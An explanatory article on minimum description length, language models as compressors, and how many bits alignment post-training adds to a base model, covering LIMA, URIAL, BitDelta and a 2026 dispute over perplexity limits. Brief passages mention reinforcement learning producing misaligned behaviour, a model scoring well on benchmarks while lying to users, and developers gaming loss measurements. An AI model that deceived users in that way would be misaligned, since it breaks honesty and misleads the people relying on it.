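# Minimum description length and what alignment training changes in a language model

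## How does a language model compress text, and what is a description length?

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for choosing the explanation of data that gives the shortest total description, counting both the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits needed to state the data using that explanation. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, building on an idea from the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had each measured the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper helped inspire Rissanen, who did not know Solomonoff's work at the time.

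A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A file compressor can use these probabilities to encode text, so the minimum description length principle can be applied to language models. Developers build a chat assistant in two steps. Pre-training fits a model to a huge body of text, and post-training adapts that model. Part of post-training, called alignment training, aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. If training is a form of compression, each step's contribution should be measurable in bits. Some researchers expect the contribution of post-training to be small. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, knowledge and abilities come from pre-training, and post-training mostly selects how the model expresses them.

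### From probabilities to bits

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. If codewords are to follow one another without commas, none may be the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives an example with three letters: a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. This rule limits how many short codewords there can be. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, so half of the available space is used up. The codeword 10 takes up another quarter. In general, a codeword of L bits takes up a share of 2^−L, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. This limit is called the Kraft inequality.

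Probabilities also add up to 1, so the natural way to spend the room is to give an outcome of probability p a share of exactly p. Setting 2^−L = p gives

L = −log₂ p

The code length of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, 1/4 takes 2 bits, 1/1024 takes 10 bits, and a certain outcome takes 0 bits. Most probabilities are not powers of 1/2, so they give fractional lengths. This is not a problem, because a long message can be encoded as a whole and its length rounded up only once.

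No code can shorten every string, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Grünwald shows that a code can shorten at most one string in 2^k by more than k bits, so it can shorten fewer than one in a million by more than 20 bits. A compressor works on English only because English sentences are a tiny subset of all strings of letters.

Arithmetic coding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an actual bit string of nearly the ideal length. Suppose a pre-trained model meets a reply of three tokens (the words or word fragments in which language models handle text) and gives them, one after another, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the token that actually came, which has width 1/2. It divides that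 part among the possible second tokens and keeps a quarter of it, leaving a width of 1/8. The third token leaves 1/64. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole reply, and if the interval lines up with the binary fractions, six binary digits are enough to pick it out:

1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits

The receiver runs the same model, makes the same first division, and finds the token whose part contains the number. It adds that token to the model's context to get the second division, and repeats this until the message ends. Intervals usually don't line up this neatly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the resulting overhead at no more than a couple of bits for the entire message, regardless of its length.

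If a chat model gives each of the same three tokens a probability of 1/2, the final interval has width 1/8 and the reply takes 3 bits to encode. That is three bits fewer than before, because the reply is now eight times as probable.

The example leaves out the bits needed to send the chat model itself, which the receiver must have to decode the 3-bit message. That may be a great many bits. It also leaves out the effect on other replies. The chat model's probabilities still add up to 1, so if the code for this reply got shorter, the codes for some others got longer. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) uses this kind of increase to define forgetting. When a model's weights change, the amount it forgets about a text is the increase in that text's code length, or zero if the length did not increase. If post-training moves a line of an old newspaper from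 40 bits to 46, the model has forgotten 6 bits of it.

### The training loss and the KL divergence

Pre-training adjusts a model to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, summed or averaged over the text. The loss is the same quantity as the code length, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that current training methods use "a maximum-compression objective". Programmers usually use natural logarithms, which give a loss in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits, so a loss of 2 nats per token means the model would compress the text to about 2.9 bits per token.

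The average of this loss over text from a source P, with a code built for a model Q, is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = average over x from P of −log₂ Q(x)

It is smallest when Q equals P, and it then equals the entropy of P, the number of bits that even a perfect model must spend. The KL divergence is the difference between the two:

KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = average over x from P of log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

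The KL divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits per sample needed to encode samples from P with a code built for Q. Suppose a chat model gives four possible opening tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the pre-trained model it was trained from gives them 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Encoding the chat model's opening tokens takes 1.75 bits on average with a code built for the chat model, and 2.625 bits with a code built for the pre-trained model. The KL divergence from the chat model to the pre-trained model is therefore 0.875 bits.

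The divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Suppose a parent model opens a reply with "Sure" with probability 1/8, and the chat model trained from it always does. The divergence of the chat model from the parent is then 3 bits. In the other direction it is infinite, because the chat model's code has no codeword for any other opening.

KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved from its parent model's, not how many bits it takes to describe the change. For example, "Answer in French" is a short instruction, but following it would raise the divergence from a parent that answers in English by hundreds of bits over a long reply.

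### Two ways to pay for the model

All the lengths so far assume that sender and receiver already share the model. When they do not, the model belongs in the bill. The oldest way to include it is the two-part code, which first states a hypothesis H and then the data D encoded with its help:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H)

MDL in its original form picks the H that makes the sum smallest. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits with four times as many 0s as 1s. Sending it literally takes 10,000 bits. A hypothesis that specifies only the number of 1s takes about 13 bits to describe, since the number lies between 0 and 10,000. The string then takes about 7,219 bits, for a total near 7,232. A richer hypothesis might specify two frequencies, one for digits that follow a 0 and one for digits that follow a 1, which takes another 13 bits. If the digits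 are independent of each other, this saves only about one bit on the data, so MDL picks the simpler hypothesis. A hypothesis that lists the string itself fits perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as sending the string literally.

The weak point is L(H), which depends on how hypotheses are encoded. For neural networks, the obvious choice of writing out every weight works badly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Sending the class labels without a model takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per image, or 166,000 bits in total. Sending a network with one million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, not counting any bits needed to encode the labels.

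The prequential code avoids this by never sending the model. It encodes each example with the model trained on the earlier ones:

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights after training on the first i − 1 examples. The usual explanation has a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including the random seed. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network and sends it to Bob. Both then train on that label, so their networks stay identical, and Alice encodes the second label with the improved network. They repeat this for the remaining labels. At the end Bob has all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any weights.

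Suppose a coin lands heads four times in a row, and a predictor estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (h + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of tosses so far and h is the number of heads. The four heads get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so encoding them takes 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 bits, or 2.32 bits in total. After the fourth toss, the predictor gives heads a probability of 5/6. Using that probability for all four tosses would have taken only 1.05 bits. The extra 1.27 bits come from encoding the tosses while the predictor was still learning.

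Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference by its standard name, regret, and treat it as a measure of the trained model's complexity. They note that every bit of a prequential message helps encode some label, so no separate part of the message describes the model. But they prove that when the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the range of weights that the training procedure produces. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the number of bits the final model would need to encode the labels of an equal number of new examples.

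Real networks can compress labels substantially. Blier and Ollivier used a prequential code to compress the CIFAR-10 labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, with a network that classified 93.3% of unseen images correctly. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they went from 199,000 bits to 4,100. They also tried MNIST with random labels, using a different code that counts the bits needed to describe the weights, with more bits for more precise weights. Ordinary training can fit random labels perfectly, but the code length settled at the length needed to encode the labels by guessing, and the part due to the weights fell to zero. A good fit to the training data is therefore not evidence of compression unless the code length includes the bits needed to describe the model.

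A drawback of the prequential code is that its length depends on the order of the examples and on the training procedure, so it is a property of a learner together with a dataset. This dependence is useful for studying post-training. If Alice and Bob both start from the same pre-trained model, the message doesn't need to include its billions of weights, only the information that the new examples add.

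### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

Both codes work within a family of models that somebody chose. Kolmogorov complexity removes the choice by admitting every computer program as a description. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity of a string x as the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U print x and halt:

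K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Ten thousand 1s in a row have a low complexity, because a loop prints them, and so do the first million digits of π. A record of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length. The conditional version hands the program another object y for free:

K(x | y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }

Let y be the first edition of a textbook a million characters long, and let x be the second edition, which differs in twenty letters. K(x) may be millions of bits, but K(x | y) is around 500, because each correction needs about 20 bits for its position and 5 for the new letter, and the program that applies the corrections is short. In the same way, K(chat model | pre-trained model) exactly measures the length of the edit that turns the pre-trained model into the chat model.

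These definitions have two practical limits. First, no program can compute K(x) for every x. A compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, but nobody can tell in general how far that bound is above the true value. Second, K(x) depends on the choice of U. Switching between two general-purpose machines or programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. This constant does not depend on x, so it becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it may still matter for a particular object.

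Solomonoff turned program length into a rule for prediction. His simplicity prior assigns an initial weight of 2^−L(H) to a hypothesis H that takes L(H) bits to write down, so each additional bit halves the weight. A hypothesis 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight, and ends up with more only if it gives the data more than 1,024 times the probability. Multiplying the prior weight by the probability of the data under H, 2^−L(D | H), gives 2^−(L(H) + L(D | H)). The exponent is minus the two-part code length, so the hypothesis with the most weight once the data are taken into account is the one with the shortest total description.

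Solomonoff's predictor keeps all the hypotheses and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Delétang and colleagues show that, on any sequence, it needs at most ℓ bits more than a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this strong guarantee proves simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The same class of predictors has other, mathematically equivalent definitions in which short programs have no special role, and the success on computable patterns comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight. Grünwald likewise defends the preference for short descriptions as a good strategy for small samples, which can work even when the world is complicated. Whether neural network training favours short hypotheses is a separate, empirical question.

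### The stages of training

Pre-training starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. The network predicts the next token of some text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. If each text appears only once, the model predicts every passage before training on it, so the sum of the losses over the run is a prequential code length for the whole body of text. The resulting model, called a pre-trained or base model, continues any document plausibly. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with a list of similar questions.

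Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on demonstrations, typically prompts paired with the kind of replies the developer wants. The loss is still minus the log probability of the next token, usually counted over the reply alone, so everything above about code length still applies. The datasets can be small. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that training a model on a small set of chat transcripts in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced its rate of misbehaviour to zero in tests where the model itself faced such dilemmas while working autonomously with software tools. The company also trains on documents about the character it wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. These look like ordinary pre-training text, so the two stages differ more in purpose than in method.

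Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the standard order as instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then optimising against it. People compare replies and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) justifies this stage partly on the grounds that demonstrations are uneven in quality and capture finer preferences poorly. The objective is no longer a code length, because there is no fixed text to compress. However, many developers add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from, which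 can be measured in bits. This penalty keeps the outputs from drifting too far.

Either kind of post-training takes fewer computing resources with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common type, the addition to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 modifies it using two 4,096 by 8 matrices, which have 65,536 entries in total, or 1/256 as many. At 16 bits per entry, they take up about a million bits. An adapter file is a description of a chat model for someone who already has the base model, so its size is an upper bound on the length of the edit.

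Other upper bounds on the description length of the same edit can differ widely. For a model with seven billion weights, listing every new weight at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits. Suppose instead that the developer made the change by fine-tuning on 1,000 replies of 300 tokens, and that the model's predictions during training encode those replies at an average of 2 bits per token. Someone who has the base model, the prompts and the training program could then rebuild the chat model from 600,000 bits. The shortest description may be shorter than either, and no general method will find it. In Solomonoff's terms, pre-training supplies a prior, which takes a very long description but only has to be described once. Given that prior, some further changes have short descriptions and others have long ones. How many bits does it then take to describe the change that alignment training adds?

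## What has the work on language modelling as compression shown?

Most measurements of language models as compressors concern the pre-trained model. They give a scale against which to judge any later change.

### Text, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues used trained models with fixed weights, together with arithmetic coding, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest was DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on internet text and books. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and the model encoded each one without access to the others. To present pixels and sound samples to a text model, they wrote each byte as a text character and appended the one bit that did not fit.

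The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original size. The conventional programs in the first four rows worked on whole files, which generally helps them find repetitions.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
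| Small network trained on Wikipedia only, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, even though those formats are designed for such data. Its weights never changed, so it must have inferred the regularities of each patch or clip from the earlier bytes in it. The compression rate did improve as each one went on. The small network could not adapt in this way, and its output for images and speech was more than twice the size of the input. For Chinchilla, the paper's abstract gives figures of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than those in its table.

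The result for text is harder to interpret. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorised articles may account for part of the 8.3%.

The last row applies the two-part code. At 2 bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of text being sent. It saves 147 megabytes more per gigabyte of text than LZMA2 does, so at the same rates the extra savings would equal the size of its weights after about 950 gigabytes. In experiments with smaller networks, Delétang and colleagues found a best model size for each amount of data, beyond which extra weights add more to the total length than they save. A prequential code would avoid sending the weights, but the training it requires took too much computation for models of this size.

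### How much the weights can hold

Developers usually store a model at two bytes per weight, which probably overstates how much information the weights contain. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the amount directly by training models on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no patterns to learn, so any reduction in their code length must come from memorising them. As the amount of random data grew, the total reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no additional data.

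For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives

7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 25 × 10⁹ bits

or about 3.15 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the 112 billion bits needed to list the weights at 16 bits each. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion weights, so the figure is an extrapolation.

Models of this size typically need around 3 bits per token to encode text they have not seen. At that rate, 25 billion bits can encode about 8 billion tokens. A training corpus of 2 trillion tokens is more than 200 times as long, so the model cannot have stored most of it, even in compressed form. Most of its gain on new text must come from regularities that many documents share.

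Twenty-five billion bits is a reasonable first estimate of the size of the prior that post-training starts from. The 600,000-bit fine-tuning run imagined in the previous section would be about 1/42,000 of that. But the estimate is based on capacity for random data, which is not the same as the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular set of weights, and it does not provide a way to encode the weights in 3.6 bits each. Ordinary compressors do not get close to that rate. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip and LZMA2 on the weights of a network with 38 million parameters, the files shrank only to 92% and 89% of their original size.

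### Code length and benchmark scores

A model that compresses text well need not be good at anything else. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether better compressors also score higher on benchmarks. They compared 31 publicly available pre-trained models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected about 100 million characters of related text for each area: web pages, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. They used recent text to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it, and gave every model the same 1,900-token context.

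Different models divide text into different tokens, so bits per token are not comparable between them. A model with longer tokens has fewer to predict, but each is harder. Huang and colleagues therefore measured bits per character:

bits per character = bits per token × tokens per character

Across the general-purpose models, the average benchmark score fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line. Within each area, the correlation was around −0.95. The pattern held across models with quite different architectures and on most individual benchmarks.

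Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series were exceptions, scoring higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They also gave suspiciously high probabilities to the text of two mathematics benchmarks, which suggested that they had trained on it, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation. The choice of text also matters. Code length predicted mathematics scores much less well on web pages than on mathematics papers, and code length on GitHub was a poor guide to general knowledge.

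The study shows that, for pre-trained models of that period, one number computed from raw text predicted the results of a dozen separate tests. This correlation does not show that better compression causes better scores. Larger models trained on more data improve on both, and the study did not vary one while holding the other fixed.

Later work qualifies the straight line. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) covered more programming languages and kinds of task, and found a logarithmic curve. The straight line may be only a local approximation of it. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 52 models compress text relative to the computation they use, and found that the ranking depends heavily on which text is compressed. Meta's Llama 3 series came third of eleven on English PDF files and last on Chinese educational web pages.

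Huang and colleagues left out chat models, reasoning that a fine-tuned model predicts replies to queries and is no longer a general-purpose compressor. They also cited the common belief that a model's intelligence comes from pre-training and stays relatively fixed during alignment. That belief is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, and the study assumed it when choosing models, so the results cannot serve as evidence for the hypothesis.

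### Ordinary text after post-training

Yuan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. Post-training made compression worse, especially in recent models, whose developers use more elaborate methods, including several stages of reinforcement learning.

Their clearest case is Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion weights for which the developer released several versions. Yuan and colleagues give a score for each version instead of its code length:

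score = (original bits per token − code length per token − 24) / log₂(operations per token)

The base model scores 0.17628 and the post-trained "Instruct" model 0.15995. Both process the same tokens with the same amount of computation, so the formula can be solved for the code length, which is 2.61 bits per token for the base model and about 3.20 for the Instruct model. In He and Lin's terms, post-training made the model forget an average of 0.59 bits per token.

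The Instruct model compresses the mixture to about 9.7% of its original size, compared with 7.9% for the base model. That difference is large by the standards of pre-training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pre-trained model with less than a twentieth as many weights, reaches 9.6%. The Instruct model's code length on ordinary text is therefore close to that of a much smaller model, and is a poor measure of what the Instruct model can do.

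Post-training changes a model's code length on ordinary text, but the change is hard to interpret, partly because code length also depends on how confident the model's predictions are. Lowering a language model's temperature setting makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so, without changing their order. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3-8B-Base from 1 to 0.7, its code length rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token. The model had lost no knowledge, since resetting the temperature restores the original probabilities. Post-training may sharpen a model's predictions in a similar way, which could account for some of the 0.59 bits.

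The measure can also miss changes that matter. The developer of Seed-OSS released two base models, one pre-trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The instruction data improved some benchmark scores, but by the same calculation the two models' code lengths differ by only about 0.002 bits per token.

The algebra suggests why. Let P be the source of the ordinary text. The entropy of P is the same for both models, so it cancels when one code length is subtracted from the other:

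H(P, chat) − H(P, base) = KL(P‖chat) − KL(P‖base)

The right-hand side compares how far each model is from ordinary text, not how far the models are from each other. Two models could behave very differently and still have the same code length on P if each predicts some passages better than the other does.

An average over P also gives almost no weight to rare situations, which may be the ones alignment training targets. Suppose the training changes only how a model responds to requests for help with a crime, one document in 100,000 contains such a request, and each of these documents then takes 300 more bits to encode. The average code length would rise by 0.003 bits per document, which is too little to notice in a measurement, although the change in behaviour might be exactly what the developer wanted.

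### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggested that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is 2 raised to the code length in bits per token. A model that needs 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

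*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures Pachocki published for the logarithm of perplexity of OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the figure fell from 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 to 1.10 for the later model. This difference of a third of a bit compounds with each token, so the later model gives the correct text of a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

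Perplexity can miss large improvements in a model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the same perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because the test set was small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

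Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published his company's loss curve, and he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objected to using it as the basis for a limit, because loss measures "the ability of raw pretrained LLMs to compress information in text" and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He says this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

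凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the numbers behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal composite measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

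His remaining objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because its code has no codeword for that text, but the model can be arbitrarily capable. Huang and colleagues had no reason to worry about this in 2024, since nobody was then trying to score badly on their texts.

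Ivanov also estimated how much of models' progress does not show up in perplexity. He studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's perplexity. These two numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity.

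This partly supports Huang and colleagues, because the base model's compression still helps predict what the finished model can do. But at the same level of compression, newer models score higher each year. Ivanov's release date variable covers every improvement apart from perplexity, including better post-training, so post-training alone cannot be credited with all 6.9 points. He is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a cap on perplexity forced them to look for progress elsewhere.

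Neither side of the dispute has settled whether post-training adds abilities or draws out existing ones. Pachocki describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from better use of what pre-training supplied. But the same numbers would appear if reinforcement learning had taught o1 something new, because pre-training loss is fixed before that stage begins.

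Good evidence shows that pre-training builds a large store of regularities and that code length tracks much of what a base model can do with them. This literature provides little evidence about alignment. Huang and colleagues used benchmarks that test knowledge, coding and mathematics, and a model could do well on all of them while lying to its users.

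## Is post-training a short edit, and how many bits does it take?

Fine-tuning usually changes every weight in a model, at least slightly. A change to billions of numbers can still have a short description, just as "double every entry" describes a change to a whole spreadsheet. Researchers who call post-training a small change have measured four different quantities:

- the compressed training data: the bits needed to send the fine-tuning examples to someone who has the base model
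- the weight difference: the bits needed to describe how far each weight moved
- the shortest program: the length of the shortest program that uses the old weights to reach a given score on a task
- the output divergence: the KL divergence between the new model's replies and the old model's

The compressed training data set an upper limit on the weight difference, as in the earlier 600,000-bit example. Anyone who has the base weights θ can repeat the training and get the new weights θ′, provided that the hardware reproduces the run exactly. Therefore

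K(θ′ | θ) ≤ bits of compressed examples + bits of script and seed + a constant

Fine-tuning on any small dataset gives a short edit, whatever the examples contain. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with seven billion weights on 750,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. Each token takes 15 bits, so the edit takes at most about 11 million bits, a ten-thousandth of the 112 billion needed to list the new weights. The resulting model may produce gibberish, so a short edit alone is not evidence that the model already had the ability it shows after fine-tuning.

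The shortest program that matches the score of θ′ is at most a small constant longer than the shortest description of θ′, because a program can rebuild θ′ from that description and run it. It can also be much shorter, since it doesn't have to reproduce the weights.

The output divergence can be large even when the description is short, as with the instruction to answer in French. For the opposite case, suppose fine-tuning makes a model answer one prompt in a million with a particular string of 1,000 random digits and changes nothing else. The digits take 3,322 bits to describe, but the average divergence is only about 0.003 bits per reply.

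### A thousand examples, or a prompt

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only selects a format for its replies. They reasoned that, if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote most of the others in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other chat models. They rated its reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's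 Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also did better than one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

The 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens. At 2 bits per token, they compress to 1.5 million bits, while listing 65 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about a trillion bits. The model trained on the examples several times, but repeating them adds no bits, since the receiver already has the text. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the replies, so they chose the final version of the model by hand.

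*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests URIAL, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts a fixed text in front of each question. The text describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three sample exchanges. It is 1,011 tokens long, or about 3,000 bits at 3 bits per token. OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With this prompt, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's chat version. The base version of Mistral 7B with the prompt also scored higher than the official fine-tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored lower with the prompt than its chat version did, 4.33 to 4.47. Lin and colleagues say that some tasks, such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents, may still need tuning.

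They also examined the output divergence token by token, by checking how the base model ranked each token in a chat model's reply. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that moved most were words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which open replies, connect sentences or introduce refusals. The KL divergence was largest at the start of a reply and shrank as the reply went on.

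These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model predicted each token from everything the chat model had written before it, and once a reply has begun with an apology, almost any model will continue it as a refusal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add that a change affecting few tokens need not be simple. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

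To find out whether the change is simple, they wrote one by hand. Their adapter multiplies the base model's probabilities by those of a small set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules make the reply more likely to end as it gets longer, shift the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, and make tokens that have already appeared less likely. An automatic judge compared the base model, Llama 2 7B, with and without the rules, against the same model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with them, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules recover only part of the benefit of fine-tuning, and Hewitt and colleagues consider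 only one of the three sample replies in their paper to be really good.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for the hypothesis. They fine-tuned on the LIMA replies with the prompts removed, so the examples contained no information about which reply belongs to which request. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally tuned one. The base model could already match replies to requests. About 80% of the time, it gave a request's own reply a higher probability than another request's reply, slightly more often than the tuned model did. But it gave both replies too little probability to produce either.

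Developers now often mix instructions into pre-training data, which would make such results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instructions, and got 43.7%.

### Counting the weights

Other researchers have looked for a short edit in the weights themselves. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, keeps only the sign of each difference, and multiplies all the signs in a matrix by one common factor. For example, differences of −0.002, +0.001 and +0.003 become −0.002, +0.002 and +0.002. It then adjusts the factors so that the resulting model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's more closely. The table shows the effect on Llama 2 7B. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives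 factual answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.96 | 13.57 |
| Chat | 45.32 | 22.74 |
| Base plus one-bit differences | 44.95 | 20.24 |

The one-bit version keeps 94% of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA and 73% of its gain on GSM8K, so the exact sizes of the differences matter little for these scores. But the differences do not have the simple structure of a LoRA adapter. When Liu and colleagues approximated them with pairs of thin matrices of rank 128, the GSM8K score fell to 11.83, below the base model's.

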